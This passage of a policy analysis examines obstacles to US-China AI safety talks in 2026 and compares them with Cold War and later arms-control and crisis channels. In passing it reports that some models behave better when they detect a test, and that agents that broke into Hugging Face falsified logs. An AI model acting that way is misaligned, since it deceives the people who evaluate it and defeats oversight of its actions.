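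Former American officials reply that talks would also give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. That is a good reason for Americans to attend, but it is also a reason for their Chinese counterparts to say little.

A better reply is that the cheating argument applies to promises of restraint, which the two governments have hardly discussed. If Beijing ignored an agreement to warn Washington about runaway agents, Washington would have wasted some time, but American developers would be no worse off. Chris McGuire, who expects very little from the talks, said they could still help build confidence, according to a VOA report on a panel discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations. The sceptics have a strong case against trading away capabilities for promises that nobody can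 check, but their case against meeting at all is much weaker.

### Export controls and the November chip rule

Linkage means making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. China needs advanced chips to train frontier models and American law stops it from buying the best ones, so Chinese officials have an obvious concession to request when the Americans ask for something on AI safety. At Geneva in 2024, the Chinese side turned the conversation to export controls. Two years later, Fudan University still called chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in AI talks. In an editorial of 12 November 2026, China Daily supported the dialogue but complained that Washington was promoting cooperation while restricting exports.

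Singer (2026) argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Washington should refuse any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. This seems right, if only because a government can abandon its commitments after companies have installed chips that nobody can take back.

Beijing may also want such a deal less than Americans assume. By mid-May, Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip one step below the best, to about ten Chinese companies, which could buy up to 75,000 each. Washington's conditions included taking a share of the revenue and testing the chips on American soil, which raised Chinese fears of tampering, according to Fudan University. Nvidia had delivered none of the chips by late May, and in November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders". China seems to prefer building its own chips to buying a limited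 number on American terms.

The best test of linkage came on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, when the US Commerce Department issued a rule on renting computing power. Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips had been using them remotely, in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Suppliers now need an American licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is also designed to stop companies splitting work between linked sites to stay under it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers on that scale.

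The limit is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is far fewer chips than a developer would use to train a frontier model. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of smuggling. American-owned companies there can avoid this requirement by reporting their purchases.

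Commerce issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent was therefore running both the AI talks and the department behind the measure most likely to disrupt them.

Beijing responded the next day. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but also asked it to return to consultation, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* reports. The foreign ministry called the rule a "typical act of economic coercion", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, suggested that the dispute could affect the coming AI talks, but neither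 ministry is known to have threatened to cancel them.

The rule took effect on the day the presidents met. They still promised more cooperation on AI, and chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or the Chinese account of the meeting, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had set the next AI dialogue for 27 November. No public account of that session had appeared by early December. On 1 December the commerce ministry attacked the rule again in a statement, carried by Xinhua, that did not mention the dialogue.

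The agreement to talk survived the new export rule, but it is not clear that the talks did. The rule was also a fairly weak test, because Beijing had other reasons to stay on good terms with Trump. In The Straits Times, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero called him Xi's "best option" for containing the chip dispute. Even so, Chinese officials used their one meeting in 2024 to protest against export controls, while in 2026 they were willing to promise more cooperation three days after a new control.

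The formal link between the AI talks and trade has tightened. United Daily News reports that the two governments prepared the November dialogue within their trade consultations. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that in late November, with the trade truce due to expire in January, Washington announced plans for 20 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods and warned that it could double them if trade talks collapsed. It also reports that Beijing put export controls on some advanced robots. If the trade talks collapsed, the two governments would lose the forum for their AI dialogue.

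Sceptics also worry about linkage in the other direction, that Washington will go easy on controls to protect its relations with Beijing. There is some evidence for this. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restrictions connected with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). The November rule shows that a coming summit does not always delay restrictions. But Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and without that scandal the rule might have come later.

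### The dispute over distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a rival's stronger model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which can reproduce much of the stronger model's performance at a fraction of the cost. In April 2026 the White House science office accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to Fudan University, the office called in its memorandum for government agencies and AI companies to share more intelligence about the practice. The Los Angeles Times points out that the office did not accuse the Chinese government of approving of the campaigns.

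The quarrel became more official during the year. Washington issued a cybersecurity notice about distillation by Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry responded on 9 September, according to Southcn, a news site in Guangdong. The US Treasury also imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups and investors over alleged theft of trade secrets. The ministry says these had no factual basis, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*, but it is unclear from the ministry's statement whether the alleged theft involved distillation.

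Part of this dispute is about safety. The White House memorandum said that the distillers deliberately strip out safeguards, so a copied model might be able to help with a cyberattack but not have learned to refuse. Officials from both countries could usefully discuss how to prevent that. But the Americans Qian spoke to want both measures against distillation and stricter export controls in order to extend the American lead, so Chinese officials are likely to treat the safety argument as a commercial one. The facts are also hard to establish, because someone distilling a model can look much like an ordinary heavy user. It would be best to argue about the alleged theft in the trade talks and discuss the missing safeguards elsewhere, but the AI dialogue is currently part of the trade talks.

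### Unequal expertise and different ideas of safety

Singer blames some of the failure at Geneva on officials' tendency to fall back on subjects they know when they can't follow a technical point. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, he writes, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. This slightly oversimplifies the Chinese delegation, which was led by diplomats but also included people from the science and industry ministries.

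China's technical expertise is now less in doubt. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's. The difficulty in 2026 is including technical experts in the talks, because trade negotiators chaired the first exchange in September. Beijing has asked for technical talks, so it would probably not object if Washington sent some evaluators. Either government could largely solve the problem by changing its delegation.

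The two sides also disagreed in 2024 about what "safety" covers. The Chinese side found loss of control rather abstract, but Chinese experts now take it much more seriously. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University told a forum in Hong Kong that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to design and train its successors, had already begun, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

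The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do. On 30 November, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called for more cautious development. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, answered at the forum that development comes first. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, preferred to follow civil aviation in setting safety standards and requiring incident reports.

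Trump also opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA. On slowing down, these Chinese experts are closer to the White House than to the heads of the leading American laboratories. They do not negotiate for Beijing, but their views suggest that talks could make progress on incident reports but not on a pause. This obstacle has probably eased the most since 2024.

### Secrets, and the companies that keep them

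A government that reports a dangerous weakness in one of its models tells a rival where to attack. Chinese developers have another reason to keep quiet, because admitting that a model had been used in a cyberattack would give Washington an argument for further restrictions. Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reports.

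Singer would deal with this by limiting what the two sides discuss. They could compare how to organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. They would not explain how they get models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge from fields such as biology. These limits would work for the first few meetings, but they exclude much of what a tester would most like to know. The obstacle has probably grown since 2024, because a flaw in a model that can hack into banks is a more valuable secret than a flaw in a chatbot.

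Companies hold most of these secrets, and governments may not know them. Singer wants the American government to work closely with frontier developers while watching for the developers' own interests. The May summit illustrates the need for care. According to Fudan University, while Trump was in Beijing, Anthropic published a report warning that Chinese laboratories could use distillation and gaps in the export controls to narrow the American lead to a few months. Anthropic could offer valuable advice on testing, but Chinese officials would know that it also wanted them to have fewer chips. American companies also disagree about the controls, which Nvidia's former chief executive had lobbied against.

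Governments can reduce their dependence on companies through domestic law. Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, suggests that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system. This is a sensible topic because each government could apply the answer at home without letting foreigners into its laboratories. But the American scheme for showing new models to the government is still voluntary, so this dependence has eased only a little.

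### What outsiders could check

Verifying claims about AI is difficult because a model is a set of computer files. Anyone who has the files can copy them without changing the originals, so a developer could delete a dangerous model in front of an inspector and keep a copy elsewhere.

Computing hardware is easier to observe. Satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment that a large computing site needs, but the photographs won't show whether the machines inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Chip sales also leave records, which the November rule relies on. National Law Review explains that exporters must keep evidence of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including their indirect owners, and must treat missing information as a warning sign.

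The Megaspeed case shows how hard such tracing can be, even for a government with legal powers to investigate. American officials began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records the following May. The investigation was continuing in November 2026, according to Mint. Foreign inspectors would find tracing even harder because they could not demand an American company's records.

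Outsiders can also check some published test results. Anyone can repeat a test on an open-weight model. If a company offers its model only as an online service, outsiders can test the current version, but the company may replace it the next day. Singer points out that tests for extreme risks are still at an early stage and largely lack common standards, and that users discover new abilities after a model's release. Some models also behave better when they seem to detect a test.

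| Claim by the other government | What outsiders could check now | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|
| "We have built no new giant computing site" | Satellite images of buildings and power lines | Chips spread over many small sites or rented abroad |
| "Our companies use only the chips we declared" | Sales records and data centres' customer lists | Smuggled chips and hidden owners |
| "This public model passed its safety tests" | The same tests, run again | Abilities the model concealed or nobody tested |
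| "Our unreleased model is safe" | The developer's own published account | The model itself, without the developer's permission |
| "We deleted the dangerous version" | Very little | Whether copies exist |
| "A person approves every major military action" | Published orders and doctrine | What happened in a particular operation |

The last claim in the table is close to what Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen. An outside observer cannot tell whether an officer approved a strike or a computer ordered it.

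Verification has made little visible progress since Geneva. Singer thinks that the field needs much more research, and that the two governments could speed it up by comparing methods. In the meantime, they can choose agreements that depend less on verification. If China warns the United States that an agent is attacking an American hospital, for example, the hospital can check its own network. Even that check is not foolproof, because agents can falsify logs, as those that broke into Hugging Face did.

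### Suspended talks and new governments

Calling off a meeting is an easy way for a government to show anger, and Chinese officers have sometimes left military hotlines unanswered in a crisis. Contact is most likely to break down when both sides most need to talk.

Military contacts held up better in November 2026. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications. A working group on avoiding dangerous encounters at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, within days of the chip rule, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). This is encouraging, but the two presidents were trying hard to get on at the time. A serious incident over Taiwan would be a much better test of these contacts. Progress on a memorandum to prevent accidents has been slow because American officials disagree among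 themselves.

The effect of elections is clearer, since the AI talks lapsed when Trump returned to office in 2025. The revived talks depend heavily on his friendship with Xi, whom he told in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That dependence is a weakness, because Trump has only two years left in office. A new Congress begins in January, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation on conflict, expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls.

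The usual remedy is to give the work to career officials with a fixed calendar and written terms. By early December, the two governments had published neither a calendar nor terms for the AI dialogue. In this respect, the talks are about as vulnerable as they were in 2024.

### Which obstacles another forum could remove

Some of these obstacles come from how Washington and Beijing have arranged their talks, and others would appear in any forum. The table starts with the ones a different forum could most easily remove.

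| Rank | Obstacle | Change from 2024 to 2026 | What another forum could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unequal technical expertise | Reversed: Beijing now asks for technical talks and a Treasury secretary leads for Washington | Invite evaluators and scientists from both countries |
| 2 | Different ideas of "safety" | Eased considerably among experts | Keep to a narrow agenda, such as incident reports |
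| 3 | Suspension when relations sour | Possibly eased, but no severe test yet | Keep meeting while the main talks stop |
| 4 | Changes of government | Little change | Run on a different country's electoral timetable |
| 5 | Linkage to export controls | Less disruptive, but the talks now sit inside trade negotiations | Separate the subject from trade, though not from the rivalry |
| 6 | Development by private companies | Eased slightly | Bring developers in, without power to bind them |
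| 7 | Reluctance to reveal secrets | Probably worse | Limit the discussion to public methods |
| 8 | No agreed way to verify claims | Little change | Sponsor research |

Linkage is the hardest of these obstacles to classify. Moving the AI talks out of the trade consultations would stop a row over tariffs from cancelling them automatically. A host other than the United States would also have fewer chip restrictions to lift, so Chinese officials would gain less by demanding that it lift them. But they could still refuse to cooperate anywhere to put pressure on Washington, and Drexel's diplomats would expect them to.

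A new forum could also make some obstacles worse. Every extra government increases the risk of leaks, and developers that hesitate to tell their own government about a flaw are unlikely to want to tell several. The more sensitive the subject, the stronger the case for a small meeting, even if a larger one would be harder to suspend.

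## How channels were arranged for nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks

Governments had to choose between small and large meetings long before AI. The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee opened in Geneva in March 1962, with five NATO countries, five Warsaw Pact countries and eight that belonged to neither alliance. France never took its seat, according to the IAEA. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the committee. Over the next six years, the Washington–Moscow hotline, a partial ban on nuclear tests and the Non-Proliferation Treaty each came from a different mix of private talks and committee work.

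### The hotline

The United States proposed "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in April 1962, as one item in a plan for general disarmament. The Soviet Union added a similar idea to its own plan in July but would not separate it from the rest. In December, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States gave the disarmament committee a paper suggesting that governments could take up such measures one at a time, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists.

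The American and Soviet delegates to the committee signed the agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, so a bilateral channel came out of a multilateral forum. Its text, in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), is mostly about equipment. The line carried typed messages, in Russian from Moscow and in English from Washington. Each side supplied the other with four sets of teleprinters for the language it would send in, and promised to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader.

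The text contains no list of emergencies. The American paper had argued that nobody needed to define them all in advance, though it proposed generally reserving the line for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal diplomacy. Leaving the details open was sensible for nuclear crises, which the two leaders would know about anyway. It suits the AI incident channel of 2026 less well, because the first person to notice a runaway agent will probably be an engineer at a company.

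The hotline worked under strain. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Washington used it to prevent Moscow from misunderstanding American fleet movements in the Mediterranean, and it was used again during the war of 1973. The two governments modernised it three times between 1971 and 1988. The superpower hotline evidently did not rule out a British one, since Britain had its own line between the prime minister's residence and the Kremlin. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement on the Improvement of the Direct Communications Link* (1987) records that Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in March 1987 to improve that line.

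### The test ban of 1963

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958, in a conference of their own. The Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to establish whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes or bombs. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said that more than three inspections a year would amount to spying, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American history. The three delegations met 353 times before the Russians walked out in January 1962, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*.

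In ADST's oral history *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), a former American official recalls that the new committee then became the main forum, while the three powers went on talking as a kind of subcommittee. Neither group made progress. Britain proposed its own plan, with fewer inspections than the American one. John F. Kennedy feared that rejecting it would make the United States look responsible for the failure. He expected the Russians to refuse it anyway, and they did.

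Informal talks also caused misunderstandings. Late in 1962 the chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had two conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Russians concluded that the United States would accept two to four inspections a year, and Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. The Americans were still correcting the record in the committee the following March. Anyone who hopes that private talks on AI will be more productive than formal ones should use an interpreter and keep a written record.

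The deadlock broke when the negotiators agreed to narrow the ban. In August 1962, Britain and the United States had offered to ban tests only in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. Averell Harriman for the United States and Lord Hailsham for Britain arrived in Moscow on 14 July 1963, and Khrushchev presided over the first meeting the next day, according to the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963). He ruled out all inspections, so the talks turned to the narrower ban. The Americans gave up a clause allowing peaceful explosions, the Russians accepted a clause on withdrawal, and the three delegations initialled the treaty on 25 July. When the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament next met, its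 Romanian chairman congratulated them.

The three governments had already failed to reach an agreement for more than three years. By 1963 they had been through the Cuban crisis, their leaders were paying attention, and they had found a treaty that needed no inspectors. Those changes probably mattered more than negotiating as three governments instead of eighteen. Underground testing continued under the treaty, and the American government began preparing larger underground tests that August.

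Britain had a place in these talks because it had nuclear weapons. It also controlled Christmas Island, a remote Pacific territory that Kennedy asked to use for atmospheric tests. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, first demanded a clearer account of what the tests were for, and wanted Washington to announce them together with a new proposal on disarmament.

The three powers then invited other countries to join the treaty. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, American officials thought Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign in order to isolate China, which would not.

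### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The two superpowers used the committee more directly for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement that Robert Trager cited as proof that hostile powers can cooperate. Each had generally refused to give nuclear weapons to other countries, and the treaty's first two articles turned that practice into law. Selezneva (2025) recounts in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* that the practice had begun to weaken by the end of the 1950s, and that Moscow had promised to help China get the bomb. Washington planned a joint NATO nuclear force that would have given West Germany a role, and serious work on a treaty became possible only after the Americans dropped the plan.

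The American and Soviet co-chairmen of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee met privately to draft a treaty. On 10 August 1967 William Foster, the American co-chairman, told the secretary of state that Moscow would jointly present a text in return for two or three small changes, according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversations* (1967). Two weeks later the co-chairmen submitted identical drafts to the committee. Lyndon Johnson said the same day that all governments could consider the text and the conference could negotiate on it (*Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, 1967).

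The drafts left the article on inspections blank because Washington's European allies already had their own inspection system and Moscow did not trust it. The superpowers filled in the article in January 1968. Meanwhile, Mexico pressed for an article committing the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Washington had wanted the treaty to be permanent, but Italy and West Germany got it limited to 25 years, with an option to extend it. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) documents these changes. It also records that American officials briefed the British the day before the joint draft appeared, and that a British diplomat feared a "free-for-all" once other countries raised their objections.

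The committee could endorse the text only unanimously. Alexei Roshchin, the Soviet co-chairman, suggested that he and Foster simply report it to the UN General Assembly, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*. In June 1968, 95 countries voted there to commend the treaty.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best precedent for turning a two-power draft into a global agreement. Other governments had about ten months to seek changes to the text, and they secured some. But the treaty divided the world into countries that could keep nuclear weapons and countries that could not. Italian officials complained of "second-class status", France and China signed only in the 1990s, and India, Pakistan and Israel refused to sign and built bombs. Cai Cuihong worries about a similar division over AI, with the AI powers forming a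 closed club.

### The biological weapons visits

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but provided no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain and described the secret Soviet weapons programme. Margaret Thatcher and George Bush confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with the evidence. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had special responsibilities as the convention's depositaries, the governments that keep its official copies, and they decided to deal with the matter among themselves.

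*The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly 2002) is the fullest account of the visits, written by David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all of them. A British–American team first saw four Soviet institutes in January 1991. Soviet officials used quarantine as a pretext to keep the visitors out of some laboratories, contradicted a technician who had admitted to work on smallpox, and said that certain milling machines were for grinding salt. A Soviet team visited four American sites that December, but Soviet officials did not ask to see any in Britain.

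After the Soviet Union collapsed, officials from the three governments met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September 1992 to try to strengthen the process. Russia said it had ended offensive research and halved the staff of its military biological programmes, according to the joint statement reproduced by FAS. It agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time. A working group would arrange reciprocal visits to military sites, with "unrestricted access", samples, interviews and recordings, according to the State Department's announcement. A senior American official said at the time that Washington did not accept everything Russia claimed, and that the statement was meant to build confidence gradually (FAS).

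British and American experts visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994, according to a British government answer to Parliament printed in Hansard. An earlier answer gives the number as five, apparently including the institute where Pasechnik had worked (Hansard, 1994). The visitors found production lines in hardened buildings and chambers for testing airborne germs. The Russians then visited an American government laboratory, a vaccine firm in Liverpool and two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer.

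Talks about military sites made no progress. Russia wanted to limit visits to two days and define each site narrowly, and it gave an account of its past work that the others thought inadequate. The last meeting took place in October 1995. The following April, the Russian foreign minister wrote to his American counterpart, who never replied.

Kelly still called the process a significant achievement. It confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites the team saw, and it encouraged Boris Yeltsin to admit in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. But it never reached the military programme, which was the main concern. Kelly regretted that the visits had become reciprocal, because Russia could answer questions about its own laboratories with accusations about American ones. But reciprocity kept the Russians taking part.

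The process also harmed the wider forum. From 1995 members of the convention were negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections, and in 1998 Bill Clinton and Yeltsin jointly urged them to finish (Public Papers of the Presidents, *Joint Statement on a Protocol to the Convention*, 1998). But Pfizer had been so worried about its commercial secrets that it let the Russians in only after Al Gore, the vice-president, intervened. Kelly thought the drug industry's anger contributed to the American rejection of the protocol in July 2001. Protecting business information was among the main American objections, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. At the convention's review conference that December, the Americans tried to end the negotiators' mandate less than two hours before the conference was due to close (Rissanen, *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, 2002).

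Britain was a full partner in this process, which makes it the nearest historical model for British technical talks with a difficult power. Britain contributed a defector and people with the expertise to understand what they saw. Kelly nevertheless thought that any successor would more likely involve only Washington and Moscow.

### Agreements between navies

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, and aircraft from both sides made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two sides reached an agreement after two rounds (FAS). The American navy secretary and the head of the Soviet navy signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972 during a summit in Moscow, but the larger arms treaties signed there overshadowed it, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*.

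The agreement sets rules for captains on avoiding collisions, keeping out of each other's formations and watching one another from a safe distance. It forbids simulated attacks, such as aiming guns at the other side's ships. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* notes that the Americans insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines. The treaty does not limit the size of either fleet, and no wider forum was involved in it.

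Officers from the two navies meet every year to review the previous year's incidents. In 2016, after close encounters in the Mediterranean, the head of the US Navy said his side had used the meeting to tell the Russians that such behaviour was unhelpful (Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief*, 2016). The meetings continued after the Soviet collapse and Russia's annexation of Crimea. The officers did not meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, but met in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Delegations had marked the agreement's fortieth anniversary with vodka, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022), but by the fiftieth, in 2022, Russia had invaded Ukraine and there was little appetite for celebrations.

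Britain signed its own agreement with the Soviet Union on preventing incidents at sea in July 1986 (Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement concerning the Prevention of Incidents at Sea beyond the Territorial Sea*, 1987). Twelve NATO members eventually had such agreements, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. Britain and Russia updated theirs in Moscow on 27 May 2021 (UK Parliament's *Protocol, done at Moscow on 27 May 2021*). Less than a month later, Russia said it had fired warning shots near a British destroyer off Crimea, which Britain denied. The agreement was of little help because it applies only beyond territorial waters, and the ship was inside them.

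Still, the naval agreements show how a British channel can work alongside an American one. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the rules first, and Britain later made a separate arrangement for its own ships.

### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China signed an agreement on maritime safety in January 1998. Its full title, as given by FAS, refers only to "a consultation mechanism". It lacked the kind of rules for ships that were agreed in 1972, and the two defence ministries did not add any until 2014, in a non-binding memorandum.

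On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for eleven days. American officials complained that their Chinese counterparts left calls unanswered for hours. The consultations agreed in 1998 were for discussing safety at scheduled meetings, so they did not help on the day. The two sides held a special session about the collision that September.

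In 2008 the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed to install a secure telephone link. A call requires the other side to agree to take it, and the ministries normally arrange calls in advance. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China refused, and its defence ministry said that Washington's conduct had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

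The silence could have several causes. Chinese officers may have no authority to speak until the party leadership has agreed on a position, which takes time. American officials have also said that China believes crisis lines reassure American forces and so encourage them to operate closer to its coast. Or Beijing may have been showing anger, as it did in August 2022, when it cancelled the maritime consultations after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The consultations resumed in April 2024.

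The Soviet cases are therefore a poor guide to what Beijing will do with a hotline. If the Chinese objection is mainly about authority, an AI channel could help if it had named technical staff who were allowed to confirm basic facts without waiting for a political decision. If the objection is about showing anger, better staffing will not help much.

### The cyber pledges of 2015

The 2015 cyber agreements are the closest of these precedents to a British channel operating beside an American one and a summit. China made the same promise to the United States, Britain and the G20 within eight weeks.

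American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing designs and negotiating plans. In February 2013 Mandiant, an American security company, traced a long campaign to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five officers from that unit, and Beijing responded by suspending a new US–China working group on cyber issues. Barack Obama signed an order in April 2015 that allowed sanctions on people who carried out or profited from such theft. By late August newspapers were reporting that sanctions on Chinese companies were close. Xi Jinping was due in Washington a few weeks later, and he sent his party's security chief, Meng Jianzhu, ahead to negotiate.

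On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by computer to benefit its own companies. According to the White House's summary, they also agreed to answer each other's requests for help in investigating cybercrime. Ministers would meet twice a year to review this cooperation, with a hotline for requests that ran into difficulty.

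The promise did not cover ordinary spying. That summer the US government had disclosed the theft of personnel records on more than 21 million people, which its officials privately blamed on China. Such files are more useful to an intelligence service than to a company, so the promise would not have prohibited stealing them. Washington wanted to exempt spying because its own agencies spy on foreign governments. The two sides had agreed to rule out only commercial theft, which the United States said it never engaged in and China could give up without admitting to it.

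Xi made a state visit to Britain the following month. The joint statement of 22 October contains almost the same promise and sets up a high-level security dialogue covering cybercrime and other subjects. Britain had not charged any Chinese officers or threatened sanctions, but it seems to have obtained the pledge because Beijing had already conceded the point to Washington and wanted the visit to go well. This is encouraging for a British channel that follows an American one, but it is little evidence of what Britain could get by going first.

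The G20 leaders, meeting in Antalya, Turkey, on 15 and 16 November, then affirmed that no country should conduct or support such theft. The rule, which the United States and China had agreed under threat of sanctions, thus became a general norm. The communiqué did not add a hotline, a regular review or a body to investigate complaints.

In October 2015, CrowdStrike, another American security company, reported that hackers linked to China had tried to break into seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies since the pledge, starting the day after it was made. *Red Line Drawn* (2016), by the security company FireEye, found a decline over a longer period. It studied 262 break-ins by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating from China or supporting its interests. The number of break-ins under way in a given month fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

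The decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so FireEye did not give the pledge all the credit. American pressure is one explanation, since the officers' indictment came in May 2014 and the threat of sanctions a year later. Another is that Xi was reorganising the army and campaigning against corruption, which would have made it harder for soldiers to hack for private clients. Much of the hacking also appears to have moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more skilful and more selective. If so, some of the apparent decline may reflect break-ins that security companies did not discover.

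These explanations are compatible. The timing suggests that the pledge confirmed a change already under way, and perhaps sped it up. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said in November 2018 that attacks had dropped dramatically after the agreement, but that China had by then gone well beyond the agreed limits.

In March that year the US trade representative also concluded that Chinese cyber theft was continuing. On 20 December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with belonging to APT10, a group that had broken into companies that run computer systems for other businesses and used them to reach their clients. Britain said the same day that the group worked for China's Ministry of State Security. Jeremy Hunt, then foreign secretary, said its activities went against commitments China had made to Britain in 2015 and as a member of the G20. Beijing denied the allegations and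 said its critics were inventing facts.

By then the American channel had lapsed. Ministers had met three times by the end of 2016. Donald Trump's first administration then replaced their dialogue with a new one, which is known to have met only once, in October 2017. It is unknown whether more meetings would have kept China to its word. But the two governments had stopped holding regular reviews before the main accusations, so they argued about the accusations through indictments and press statements. China's separate promise to Britain did not prevent the hacking, but it gave British ministers a specific commitment to cite. The Cyber Dialogue reported in 2026 suggests that the British government still saw some value in talking.

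### The precedents compared

| Channel | Who talked | What they exchanged | Relation to a wider forum | Under strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | US and Soviet delegates, then leaders | Typed messages | Signed by delegates to the eighteen-nation committee | Used in the wars of 1967 and 1973 |
| Test ban, 1963 | US, British and Soviet envoys | Drafts and concessions | Settled outside the committee, then opened to others | Agreed after Cuba, but underground tests continued |
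| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | US and Soviet co-chairmen | Draft articles | Other countries amended it; the General Assembly commended it | Widely accepted, with important absentees |
| Biological visits, 1992 | US, British and Russian officials and scientists | Site visits and accounts of past work | Ran beside the convention and hurt talks on its protocol | Stopped by 1996 |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 and 1986 | Navies; Britain had its own agreement | Rules for captains; yearly reviews on the US side | None | US–Russian reviews continued until at least 2021 |
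| US–China military lines, 1998 and 2008 | Defence ministries | Consultations and arranged calls | None | No timely answer in 2001 or 2023 |
| Cyber pledges, 2015 | Leaders and ministers | Promises and requests for help | The G20 repeated the promise | Break-ins fell; accusations of breach followed |

### Where the comparisons with AI fail

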